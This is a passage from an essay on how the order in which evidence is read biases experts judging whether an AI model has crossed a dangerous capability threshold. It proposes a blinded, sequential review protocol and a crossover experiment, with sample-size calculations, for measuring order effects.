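*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* found that the method did not improve accuracy, but that correcting and then averaging the analysts' probabilities reduced the mean error by 61 percent. The correction makes each person's probabilities add up to 100 percent. For example, if a reviewer gives a 70 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold and a 50 percent chance that it has not, subtracting 10 points from each gives 60 and 40 percent. This requires reviewers to state probabilities for both answers, which takes very little time.

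### Separate scores before a verdict

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony propose dividing a large decision into smaller judgments. Their mediating assessments protocol has three rules. The company chooses a few questions in advance. People score each question using only the evidence that bears on it, independently of the other scores and of one another. Nobody discusses the overall decision until all the scores are on display, unless someone discovers a fact that settles it, such as accounting fraud at a company they plan to buy.

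For a threshold on novel weapons, reviewers might score separately whether the model has good new ideas, whether it acts on the flaws it notices, and whether its designs would work in a laboratory. A win by two generalist teams could then raise the scores on the relevant questions without improving a reviewer's opinion of everything else. Separate scoring is mainly meant to reduce the tendency to interpret new evidence in favor of the leading conclusion.

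The protocol grew out of research on hiring. In 1956, Kahneman replaced the Israeli army's overall interview ratings with separate scores for six traits. A simple average of the six predicted recruits' performance better than the old ratings had. An intuitive rating was also useful if the interviewer made it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. The protocol therefore delays intuition instead of banning it, and sets no fixed weights for the scores.

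These findings concern the accuracy of predictions, so they don't show whether separate scores reduce order effects. Evidence from business decisions is limited. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol's main features said that the protocol saved time and, in several cases, had led to better decisions, but quantitative results will take years, according to the article.

The extra work is small if a report already has a chapter for each question. Within a chapter, a reviewer can still give too much weight to the latest evidence, and separate scores can count the same skill several times. The article also suggests ranking each new case against a growing list of earlier ones. A capability review should keep that list fixed, because the same performance would otherwise rank lower as stronger models joined it, bringing back the drift described by range-frequency theory.

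### Shuffled attempts and fixed reference cases

When people grade many attempts at a task, a company can mix the new model's work with work by older models and by people without AI, remove the labels and shuffle everything. This keeps graders who become stricter over time from skewing the comparison between models, and keeps a run of strong attempts from always affecting the same model's grades.

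The Canvas grading data suggest how large the benefit could be. Marks fell by about 0.2 standard deviations over roughly 50 positions in the queue. Suppose a grader marks 30 attempts by an old model and then 30 by a new one, and becomes stricter at the same steady rate:

0.2 / 50 × 30 = 0.12 standard deviations

The new model would appear that much worse even if the two were equally good. Shuffling removes this bias on average, though chance can still put more of one model's attempts late in any single queue.

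The company can detect changes in grading between sessions by including the same few plans, unlabeled, in every batch as fixed reference cases. If these plans average 6.0 in June and 5.2 in November, the graders have probably become stricter by 0.8 points, and a November score of 5.5 is comparable to 6.3 in June. This correction assumes that graders became stricter by the same amount across the whole scale. It also stops working once graders recognize the plans, so the company needs either new graders or several sets of plans that it has already compared with one another.

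BenZvi's lecture *Measurement and Bias* lists a related technique that physicists use, inserting fake data to keep expectations from influencing an analysis. A capability team could have experts write a plan at the level of the threshold and then check whether graders place it there. Because a real weapons plan would be dangerous, the test should use a harmless equivalent, such as a plan to defend against an imaginary crop disease.

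### Rules written before the results

The order of the results has less influence on the standard if a company decides in advance what the threshold means and which results would lead to which action. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue that a capability threshold should be convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat and easy to resolve, so that experts reviewing the results can agree whether the model has passed it. Disagreements about the threshold do much less harm while a company is designing its tests than during the final assessment. The paper draws on practical experience with cybersecurity tests and does not test its advice experimentally.

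Choices about how to analyze results matter too. Suppose there are three reasonable ways to score a test, and each has a 20 percent chance of making a model above the threshold look safe. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one looks reassuring is:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, or 49 percent

Real scoring methods overlap, so the true figure would be lower. But a team that chooses its method after seeing the results could miss far more crossings than the 20 percent it expects.

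In blind analysis, physicists deal with this problem by hiding the answer until the method is final. In one variant, they add a secret number to the answer and subtract it only at the end. A capability team could similarly decide how to treat crashed runs, refusals and suspected cheating before seeing the model names and total scores.

Some capability thresholds are too broad for a numerical rule, and tests can become useless between when a company writes a rule and when it applies it. A company should therefore be able to change a rule, but it should record the reason and what the verdict would have been under the old rule. Otherwise, reviewers who dislike a result could look for a fault in the rule and use it as a reason to abandon the rule.

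### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have developed the most detailed rules about who sees what and when, to prevent errors like one in 2004, when FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) reports that the examiners studied Mayfield's prints alongside the crime scene print without first evaluating each one separately. An official inquiry found that this probably encouraged circular reasoning, in which features of Mayfield's prints guided what examiners saw in the crime scene print. The colleagues who checked the match already knew the first examiner's conclusion.

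Under sequential unmasking, which forensic scientists proposed in 2008, examiners must analyze and document the crime scene evidence before they see anything from the suspect. They can change their analysis freely afterward, provided they record the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this was too permissive, because documenting a biased change doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, adds a statement of confidence and limits later changes. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. If an examiner wants to change a judgment they made with high confidence, the laboratory could require a second examiner to review it blind, or forbid the change.

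In 2021, Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to all forensic decisions, including those that don't involve comparing two samples. Examiners begin with the actual evidence. They then receive other relevant information in sequence, starting with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least biasing, meaning that it pushes least strongly toward one conclusion. Irrelevant information stays out of the file.

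In a capability review, the actual evidence is what the model produced, such as transcripts, designs and plans. The draft assessment, the verdict on the previous model and colleagues' opinions come later. In *Biased and Biasing* (2025), Dror recommends that jurors listen to a recording before they read its transcript, because the transcript affects what they hear. Similarly, reading the company's account of an exchange first may affect how a reviewer interprets the exchange itself.

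*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a photograph of an unknown criminal with three possible matches. They judged a face to be more similar when told that facial recognition software had found it more similar, even though the researchers had assigned this information at random. An automated test score could influence experts in the same way if they see it before they examine the model's work.

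The same paper mentions a test in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgments after hearing about the context. Some of those changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, since Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite another study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10 percent of the time anyway.

### Trials, casework and criticism

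Context can bias people, but delaying it may not reduce the bias. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) tested the effect of delay on 308 people, 259 of whom had no experience of assessing risk in real cases. Participants used a standard scale to score a fictional sex offender's risk of committing another crime. The correct score was below average. Participants then said whether their own assessment of the risk would be higher than the score, lower or the same. Some also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim, either before or after they applied the scale.

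| Irrelevant details | Participants who departed from the score |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Before applying the scale | 76% |
| After applying the scale | 72% |

Almost everyone who departed from the score considered the man more dangerous than it indicated. Delaying the details made hardly any difference, and the results were about 7.5 times as likely if the delay had no benefit as if it had one. When the researchers excluded people who had applied the scale incorrectly, this ratio fell to 2.75, which is weak evidence against a benefit.

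A second experiment had a similar result. In *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 people scored a victim's statement on four criteria and then judged whether it was credible. Background information strongly affected the credibility judgment but not the four scores, whether people read it before or after scoring.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who support the method, objected to the first experiment. They pointed out that the method excludes irrelevant information rather than just delaying it, and that real examiners don't learn the correct score halfway through. Oberlader and Verschuere replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) that psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance about which information is irrelevant, so they will often use it. They also agreed that future experiments should use professionals and test the method's other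 parts, such as documenting changes.

Both experiments suggest a weakness in simply moving biasing material to the end. People made their final judgment soon after reading it, when a recency effect would give it the most weight. A careful early score also helps little if reviewers can ignore it. A capability review could exclude irrelevant material entirely and require reviewers to explain any difference between their final verdict and their earlier scores.

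Few laboratories have adopted such measures. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* (2025) describes a pilot in the questioned-documents section of Costa Rica's national forensic laboratory. The pilot combined linear sequential unmasking with training and blind proficiency tests, in which examiners don't know that a case is a test. The laboratory regards the pilot as a basis for wider use. Because the pilot introduced the three measures together, it is hard to tell how much unmasking contributed to the results.

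Forensic scientists have also considered using the method for other kinds of work. *Operation makalu air crash* applies the three criteria to identifying air crash victims, and warns that knowing about a missing person's teeth could bias an examiner who is examining a body. But *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a 2026 review, found it unclear how investigators could follow the method at a crime scene, where they need information to decide what to look for. A capability expert has the same difficulty when choosing which of a model's abilities to probe next.

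Withholding the wrong information can do serious harm. In a letter to the journal that published the extended method, Freeman and Strömmer (2021) described how the pathologist in the George Floyd case, to avoid bias, declined to watch the video of a police officer kneeling on Floyd's neck before doing the autopsy. They argued that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point and should not be hidden. They suggested instead changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the race or occupation of the people involved, and asking whether the conclusion would change. A capability reviewer could ask whether the same transcript would seem as reassuring if it came from a rival company's model.

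The criteria don't always determine an order either. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's allegation of abuse. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview, watch the recording and then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording first. Those who started with the recording considered it the most accurate evidence, while others thought the child's emotions might bias them. Capability reviewers could similarly disagree about whether to start with a vivid transcript or a table of scores.

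Critics also argue that context makes judgments more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model by William Thompson that partly answers this objection. In this model, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if disturbing but irrelevant details lead an examiner to accept weaker evidence of a match. This doesn't apply to context that is real evidence. For example, a previous determination can be very informative about a similar AI model, which is a reason to show it to reviewers later rather than withhold it.

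*A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* reports that laboratories' measures against bias have affected efficiency to different degrees, and recommends simple, cheap ones. *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* adds that flaws in the research limit how far its findings apply to real casework. For an AI developer, the most burdensome requirement would probably be a coordinator who reads all the evidence, controls access to it and takes no part in the verdict.

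### Recording a view without hardening it

Sequential unmasking requires people to record a view early, but stating an interim verdict doubled the order effect in the Polish legal experiment. Stating a view early could also make people cling to it. Otgaar and colleagues cite a study in which students playing jurors tended to give the same final verdict as their tentative one. That doesn't prove that stating the verdict hardened it, since students who found the early evidence convincing may still have found it convincing later.

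Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* (2022) describes another mock-jury experiment, in which the researchers expected jurors' initial leanings to strengthen the influence of early evidence. Instead, what jurors learned last had more influence. When the incriminating evidence came first and the exonerating evidence last, 32 percent voted to convict, compared with 40 percent when the presentation was balanced.

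Reviewers could reduce the conflict by recording a judgment about each piece of evidence but no interim verdict on the model. After reading about the flawed attack plans, a reviewer could write down how much more likely such plans would be if the model had not crossed the threshold than if it had. This preserves an early reading of the evidence without committing the reviewer to an answer. In the credibility experiment, background information affected the overall judgment but not the scores on the four criteria, which gives some reason to think this approach could help. But Qiao and Lagnado's results suggest that order may also change how strong a piece of evidence seems, so different reviewers should still read the evidence in different orders.

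Reviewers need to commit to an overall view before they read the company's draft, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the draft changed it. They should probably do this once, after reading all the direct evidence, and keep the figure private. Committing to a view can make people more reluctant to change it, and some of that reluctance is useful at this stage. In a 1955 experiment, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found that people who wrote down their own judgments before hearing other people's wrong answers were less likely to go along with those answers.

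Rules that limit later changes to a reviewer's judgment need an exception for new facts. Forbidding any change to a confident judgment may make sense for a fingerprint, which stays the same, but it would be dangerous in a capability review if a software fault had lowered the scores. Reviewers should be free to revise their judgments after a correction. A change made only because the reviewer read a colleague's opinion should be checked. Someone who has not recorded an earlier view could do this, though it would take another person's time.

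### When reviewers speak in turn

If reviewers announce their verdicts one after another, later speakers may reasonably copy earlier ones. Economists call this an information cascade. Once it starts, further verdicts add no information, because they no longer depend on what the speakers themselves think of the evidence.

Suppose seven reviewers must decide in turn whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Each reviewer's private view is right 70 percent of the time, whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. Each reviewer hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them, and knows how accurate the others are.

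The first reviewer announces their own view. If the second agrees, they say the same. If the second disagrees, the two views balance exactly, and suppose the second reviewer tosses a coin. The possible outcomes for the first two verdicts are:

both right: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

both wrong: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

one of each: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21

If the first two verdicts agree, the third reviewer should copy them. A contrary private view only cancels the first verdict, and the second still counts for something, even though it may have come from a coin toss. Everyone after that is in the same position. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the third reviewer starts afresh. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore:

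0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) = 0.247, or about 25 percent

With a secret ballot, the majority is wrong only if at most three of the seven are right. The chance of this is about 13 percent:

0.3⁷ + 7 × 0.7 × 0.3⁶ + 21 × 0.7² × 0.3⁵ + 35 × 0.7³ × 0.3⁴ = 0.126

If reviewers keep their own view when the evidence balances, instead of tossing a coin, two agreeing verdicts are more informative and cascades toward the wrong verdict are rarer.

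| Procedure | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 30% |
| Seven speak in turn and toss a coin when views balance | 25% |
| Seven speak in turn and keep their own view when views balance | 17% |
| Majority of seven secret votes | 13% |

In the version with coin tosses, there is a 79 percent chance that the first two verdicts agree and the other five reviewers contribute nothing. Real meetings differ from this model because people give reasons, which lets listeners notice a weak argument. But a senior person who speaks first may start a cascade alone. A secret ballot offers less protection if all the reviewers have read the same misleading summary, because their errors are not independent.

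The U.S. Food and Drug Administration changed its voting procedure because of such concerns. Its advisory committees, panels of outside experts that make recommendations on drugs and other medical products, used to vote one member at a time. In 2007, the agency began moving to simultaneous voting. Each member now publicly states and explains their vote after everyone has voted.

The economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord analyzed the committees' votes and found evidence of herding under the old procedure. They couldn't observe members' private opinions, so their estimates depend on a statistical model of how each member would have voted alone. Evidence of herding doesn't prove that simultaneous votes lead to better recommendations. Members still discuss the product before voting, so an influential early speaker can affect everyone's vote under either procedure. A capability panel could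 avoid this by asking members for private probability estimates before the discussion as well as after it.

### A protocol for one model

The following protocol combines these designs for a decision about novel biological weapons. It uses four reviewers, a coordinator who gives no verdict, and an officer who makes the determination. All the numbers are invented.

Before the results arrive, the coordinator writes a neutral question, "What is the probability that this model has crossed the threshold?", and allows any answer from 0 to 100 percent. The reviewers agree on what the threshold means and on a starting probability of 20 percent. The company commits to stronger safeguards if the panel's final median is above 10 percent. The coordinator shuffles the plans and designs and mixes them with unlabeled reference cases, and separate graders then score them.

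The coordinator sorts the evidence into four packs: automated tests (A), biological design tasks (B), trials with people (C) and experts' attempts to get help with weapons (D). Each reviewer receives the packs in one of the four orders in the counterbalancing table. Within each pack, samples of the model's work come before the scores.

| Step | What the reviewers see | What each reviewer records |
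|---|---|---|
| 1 | The threshold, the question and the decision rule | Agreement on what they mean |
| 2 | The four packs, one at a time | A likelihood ratio and a confidence level for each pack, but no verdict |
| 3 | All the results on one page, with any corrections | Changes to the ratios, with reasons, then a first private probability |
| 4 | Determinations on earlier models, the staff survey and the company's draft assessment | A second private probability, with a reason for any change |
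| 5 | Everyone's figures and reasons at the same time, followed by discussion | A final probability, submitted simultaneously |

The file leaves out the release date, the commercial stakes and colleagues' informal opinions. Outside reviewers can follow the same steps if the company sends them the packs before it sends its draft.

Suppose the second reviewer reads the packs in the order B, D, A, C and gives them likelihood ratios of 1/2, 1/3, 2 and 3. The product is 1, so the evidence leaves the starting probability at 20 percent. But the reviewer's first private probability is 35 percent. The coordinator asks for an explanation and has the reviewer reread packs B and D, since simple self-review eliminated recency effects among staff auditors. The gap may be legitimate, for example if packs B and D reflect the same weakness and the reviewer's ratios counted it twice. It may also come from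 reading the impressive trials with people last.

The panel's figures might then develop as follows:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draft (step 3) | 10% | 35% | 15% | 20% | 17.5% |
| After the draft (step 4) | 8% | 25% | 9% | 12% | 10.5% |
| After discussion (step 5) | 8% | 20% | 10% | 14% | 12% |

The company strengthens its safeguards because 12 percent is above the limit of 10. The officer can depart from the rule only by sending the board written reasons and all three rows of figures. The board can then see that the median fell by 7 points after the reviewers read the draft and the verdicts on earlier models. If the reviewers' only reason for lowering their estimates was that the company had cleared the previous model, the board should ask how close that earlier decision was.

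If each pack takes half a day to read, the four reviewers spend eight working days on the packs alone. A company could use a shorter version for models far below a threshold, provided it decides in advance which results would trigger the full one.

If a striking result arrives after the final vote, the coordinator adds it to the relevant pack and the reviewers return to step 3, where they see it on the same page as everything else. If the result suggests an immediate danger, the company can restrict the model during this second review. The determination can wait until the reviewers have reread the older evidence.

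## How to test a review process for order effects

Every safeguard in that protocol takes reviewers' time, and a company can't tell which ones it needs until it knows how much order affects its own reviewers. A developer, a government institute or an outside evaluator such as METR could measure the effect in an experiment that uses past models, so that no release depends on the result.

### Building the cases

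The organizers would turn the evidence on each past model into a short file with two packs, an alarming one with results suggesting that the model had crossed the threshold and a reassuring one with results suggesting that it had not. For Mythos 5, the alarming pack would include the generalist teams' win in the crop disease exercise, and the reassuring pack would include the attack plans with critical gaps.

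The files have to take much less time to review than a real safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months examining one published argument that a Google model was safe, which is too much work to ask of hundreds of reviewers. But auditors gave more weight to the evidence they read last more often when the material was long, so a two-hour file may understate the effect in a real review.

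The evidence also needs to conflict, and the case needs to be close. Barrett and his colleagues each read Google's argument alone at the start and already found it clearly incomplete. Order could hardly change the verdict in a case that clear. A separate group should therefore judge the files first, so that the organizers can choose cases near the company's cut-off. The organizers could also include one file whose evidence all points the same way. The belief-adjustment model predicts no order effect there, so a large difference between orders would be a reason to check the procedure.

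A computer then randomly assigns each reviewer to an order, separately for biologists and AI researchers so that both orders get the same mix of expertise. Reviewers can open the second pack only after finishing the first, but they can then look back at the first, as they could at work. At the end, each reviewer gives a probability from 0 to 100 percent that the model has crossed the threshold, and then a yes-or-no determination. They give no interim verdict, because that could change the final one.

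### Separate groups or a crossover

In the simplest design, each reviewer judges one file, and half the reviewers read the alarming evidence last. This between-reviewer design is easy to analyze, but differences in how strict reviewers are can hide an order effect.

Comparing each reviewer with themselves would remove much of this noise, but the same person can't judge the same case twice. On the second reading they already know all the evidence, so its order no longer determines what they learn first, and they may repeat their earlier answer. Waiting a few weeks may not help, since many students in the pilot for the Polish legal experiment recognized the cases they had seen before.

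A crossover design uses two matched cases instead. Each reviewer judges one with the reassuring pack last and the other with the alarming pack last:

| Group | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model A, reassuring last | Model B, alarming last |
| 2 | Model A, alarming last | Model B, reassuring last |
| 3 | Model B, reassuring last | Model A, alarming last |
| 4 | Model B, alarming last | Model A, reassuring last |

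The two cases don't have to match perfectly, because equal numbers of reviewers see each case in each evidence order and in each position, first or second. The main risk is that the first case affects a reviewer's judgment of the second, through contrast or assimilation. A gap of several weeks between cases would reduce this effect. The organizers can also analyze only each reviewer's first case, as a smaller between-reviewer study without this effect.

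### What to measure

The mean shift is the average probability when the alarming pack comes last minus the average when the reassuring pack comes last. A positive shift means a recency effect, and a negative shift means a primacy effect.

The second measure is the share of determinations that flip when the order changes. Suppose 60 percent of reviewers answer "crossed" with the alarming pack last and 45 percent do with the reassuring pack last. Then at least about 15 percent of reviewers would have answered differently in the other order, and the true share could be higher because flips in opposite directions cancel out. A crossover can't count flips exactly either, since a reviewer's two answers might differ because the two models differ or because people are inconsistent. To estimate how often that happens, the organizers could have some reviewers judge both cases in the same order.

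The third measure is the shift near the cut-off. If the company strengthens its safeguards when the estimated risk is above 10 percent, an increase from 8 to 13 percent changes the decision, but an increase from 60 to 80 percent does not. For close cases, the study should report how many reviewers gave estimates above 10 percent in each order. It should also repeat the analysis using log odds, because an increase from 2 to 6 percent is only 4 points but triples the estimated risk.

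### How much reviewers disagree anyway

A test for order effects has to distinguish them from ordinary disagreement between reviewers. Nobody appears to have published figures on how much reviewers agree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but some recent studies report agreement on similar judgments.

The clearest figures come from a mental health study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated the same 360 AI responses on eight factors, using shared instructions and a calibrated scoring guide. Agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most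 dangerous. Much of the disagreement was systematic, with the psychiatrists' average ratings up to 1.69 points apart on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist emphasized safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context.

Capability reviewers might agree with each other more than reviewers of care do, since they judge what a model can do rather than what good care looks like. If some are consistently stricter than others, a crossover has a large advantage, because a reviewer's usual strictness affects both of their answers and cancels out when the two are compared.

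*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a task closer to a capability review. Nine cybersecurity experts saw the same test tasks and estimated how much an AI model able to solve them would help attackers. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. Experts should arguably have been less certain of estimates far from the group average, but the correlation between distance and stated uncertainty ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value for attacks without AI and gave a figure three times lower. A study of order effects should check that reviewers have understood the file, or such mistakes will add to the noise in its results.

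Reviewers may disagree more about an overall verdict than about its parts. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewing AI answers agreed well on whether an answer had the right scope (0.83 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement) but poorly on whether it was fit to publish (0.29). These figures are tentative because only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer.

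The same paper illustrates a statistical trap. Reviewers gave the same verdict on hallucinations for 74 percent of answers, yet kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, was negative. This can happen whenever one verdict is much more common than the other, as "not crossed" probably will be. Suppose two reviewers judge 20 models, and each says that two have crossed, but never the same two. They agree on 16 models, or 80 percent. Two people who each say "not crossed" 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent by chance, so:

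kappa = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11

AC1 uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement here and gives 0.76. Readers can't tell from either number that the reviewers never agreed on a crossing, so a study should publish the full counts.

Other expert panels have collected suitable data without publishing it. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies from shared evidence sheets, but the institute kept individual grades confidential and published only averages. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues revised their scores until few disagreements remained. Such revision may improve the scores, but it hides how far apart the reviewers were at first. A study of order effects should save every reviewer's answers before any discussion.

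Reviewers who all read the evidence in the same order could make the same error, so high agreement among them would not rule out an order effect.

### The statistical model

A mixed model separates the effect of order from differences between reviewers and between cases:

y_ij = μ + δ × O_ij + γ × T_ij + u_i + v_j + e_ij

- y_ij is the probability that reviewer i gives for case j.
- μ is the average answer to a first case, across both orders.
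- O_ij is +½ if the alarming pack came last and −½ if the reassuring pack did, so δ is the mean shift between the two orders.
- T_ij is 0 for a reviewer's first case and 1 for the second, so γ is any general change between them, such as reviewers becoming stricter.
- u_i is how far reviewer i tends to be above or below the average reviewer.
- v_j is how far case j tends to be above or below the average case.
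- e_ij is whatever remains, including inconsistency.

Suppose μ is 30 percent and δ is 12 points. A reviewer who usually answers 8 points below average judges a first case that usually gets answers 5 points above average. The model predicts an answer of 30 + 6 − 8 + 5 = 33 percent if the reviewer reads the alarming pack last, and 30 − 6 − 8 + 5 = 21 percent if the reassuring pack comes last.

Order is a fixed effect because the study is about these two particular orders. Reviewers and cases are random effects because they are samples from larger groups that include future reviewers and models. With only two cases, however, the analysis can't estimate how much cases vary in general, so it should treat case as fixed and limit its conclusions to those two. For the yes-or-no determinations, a logistic version of the statistical model predicts the odds of answering "crossed".

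This model assumes that order shifts everyone equally, but in Sarnoff's card experiment a minority of people accounted for nearly all of the effect. If a quarter of reviewers shift by 40 points and the rest by none, the mean shift is 10 points, even though no reviewer shifts by that amount. Analysts can let δ vary between reviewers, but each person must judge several cases in each order. With only one case per order, analysts can't distinguish a reviewer who is sensitive to order from one who is inconsistent.

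### How many reviewers a study needs

For a study with separate groups, the number of reviewers depends on d, the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of individual answers:

n per order = 15.7 / d²

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance.

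When people in the Polish legal experiment rated each case once, order shifted the average rating by 0.84 points. Bessis and colleagues report standard deviations of 2.79 and 2.97 for the two orders. Dividing the shift by a typical value of 2.9 gives an effect size (d) of about 0.29, and a similar study would need about 185 people per order to detect it. The shift among German auditors was 12 points with a standard deviation of about 20, which gives a d of 0.6.

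In a crossover, the total is 15.7 × (1 − r) / d², where r is the correlation between a reviewer's answers to the two cases, apart from any effect of order. The last column of the table uses r = 0.5.

| Size of the effect | d | Reviewers per order, separate groups | Total, separate groups | Total, crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish legal experiment | 0.29 | 185 | 370 | 93 |
| German auditors | 0.6 | 44 | 88 | 22 |
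| Large effect | 0.8 | 25 | 50 | 13 |

Even if r were zero, a crossover would need half as many people as a design with separate groups, because each person judges two cases. The formulas give slightly too few people for the smallest studies.

The Polish researchers found a clear order effect with only 120 people, who gave 715 final ratings of six cases. Their statistical model removed the large differences between cases, which the 2.9 figure includes. They also included the ratings given after an interim verdict, which showed a larger order effect.

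Flips in the verdict are harder to detect than shifts in reviewers' probabilities, because a yes-or-no answer contains less information. Detecting the difference between 45 and 60 percent of reviewers answering "crossed" takes about 170 reviewers per order. If their probabilities follow a bell curve, comparing those probabilities directly would take about 110 per order.

A company that hopes to show that order does not matter needs a study large enough to rule out harmful shifts, because a small study can miss a real effect. Suppose the company considers shifts under 5 points harmless. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it needs about 123 reviewers per order to estimate the shift to within 5 points either way, and still more to be confident of ruling out shifts of 5 points or more.

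### Why one panel of ten cannot settle the matter

If a company split its usual panel of ten into two groups of five, it would get a very uncertain estimate of an order effect as large as the one among the German auditors. An observed shift of 12 points would have a 95 percent interval from about −17 to +41 points, which is compatible with primacy, no effect or very strong recency.

A significant result would also be misleading. With five people per order, the observed shift must exceed about 29 points to be significant, so a study that detected a true shift of 12 points would estimate it at more than twice its actual size.

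Using more cases reduces the error that comes from the order effect varying between cases, which adding reviewers can't do. Suppose the effect averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points between cases. With two cases, the estimate of the average has a standard error of at least 7 points (10/√2), even with a thousand reviewers. With eight cases, the minimum falls to 3.5 points.

A test can get enough reviewers by combining panels. With a separate group of reviewers for each order, nine panels of ten would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one found among the German auditors, provided that every panel includes both orders. Otherwise, a difference between panels could look like an order effect.

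Few organizations could recruit hundreds of qualified people on their own. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for a study that took weeks or months, and nine accepted. At that rate, recruiting 370 reviewers would require approaching nearly 1,800 people, while recruiting 22 for a crossover study would require approaching about 105. Organizations can recruit more people by working together. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gathered judgments from more than 270 experts, including staff at the British and Korean AI safety institutes. However, these experts rated risks in general, which takes less specialized knowledge than judging whether a model could replace a weapons scientist.

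### Secrecy, familiar models and missing answers

Much of the best evidence is confidential, and some would be dangerous to share, but organizations can combine results without exchanging it. Each could build files from its own models and show them to its own staff or to trusted outsiders, as Anthropic did when it gave METR non-public material for its review of the February Risk Report. It would then share only anonymous codes for the reviewer and case, the order, and the two answers. The statistical model would need an extra term for organization. A government institute could run the analysis for developers unwilling to send even this data to a rival.

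No one knows the correct answer for most cases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents, while experts on biological weapons must reason about attacks that have never happened. The study can still show that order changes judgments, but not which order produces better ones. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to an AI system that helps assess bids for contracts, comparing how well the system agrees with a person to how well two people agree with each other.

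Reviewers may recognize an old model and recall the company's verdict. Changing names and dates helps, but a distinctive result can still reveal which model it is. The organizers could use unreleased snapshots, or ask reviewers at the end which model they thought it was. They should keep everyone in the main analysis and then check whether the finding holds among those who guessed wrong. Excluding reviewers who recognized the model from the main analysis could bias the comparison if one order makes the model easier to recognize.

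Evidence with a natural order, such as scores that rise during training, should stay together in one pack, with dates. The organizers should tell reviewers that a computer set the order of the packs, so that nobody assumes the last pack is the most recent or the most important. This warning could make reviewers more careful than they are at work, so a larger study could give it to only half of them.

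### AI models as pilot reviewers

The organizers can use AI models to test the materials at little expense before any expert reads them. They could ask one to identify the model behind each file, which would reveal clues they had missed, or to find questions that can be read in more than one way. They could also practice the whole analysis on its answers.

Those answers are a poor guide to how people will respond. For the same six legal cases, a planner would estimate that the study needed about 60 people per order using GPT-4o's order effect, about 1,700 using GPT-5.2's, and 185 using the human data. Repeated runs don't solve this problem, because asking one model 720 times is closer to asking one reviewer 720 times than to asking 720 reviewers.

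Simulated experts also disagree too little. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert personas and compared its estimates with those of the human experts. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and the personas varied less than the people did. A study that used this smaller spread to set its sample size would recruit too few reviewers.

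Adding more AI models may not help. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 alone approved 17 of 50 medical answers that the stricter of two clinicians had rejected. A panel of four AI judges that required two approvals still approved 16, and requiring all four to approve roughly halved that number. AI models can also misjudge which cases will divide people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 scientists, describes an AI system that predicted agreement where two experts disagreed and disagreement where they agreed. Organizers should therefore use a small group of people to find close cases.

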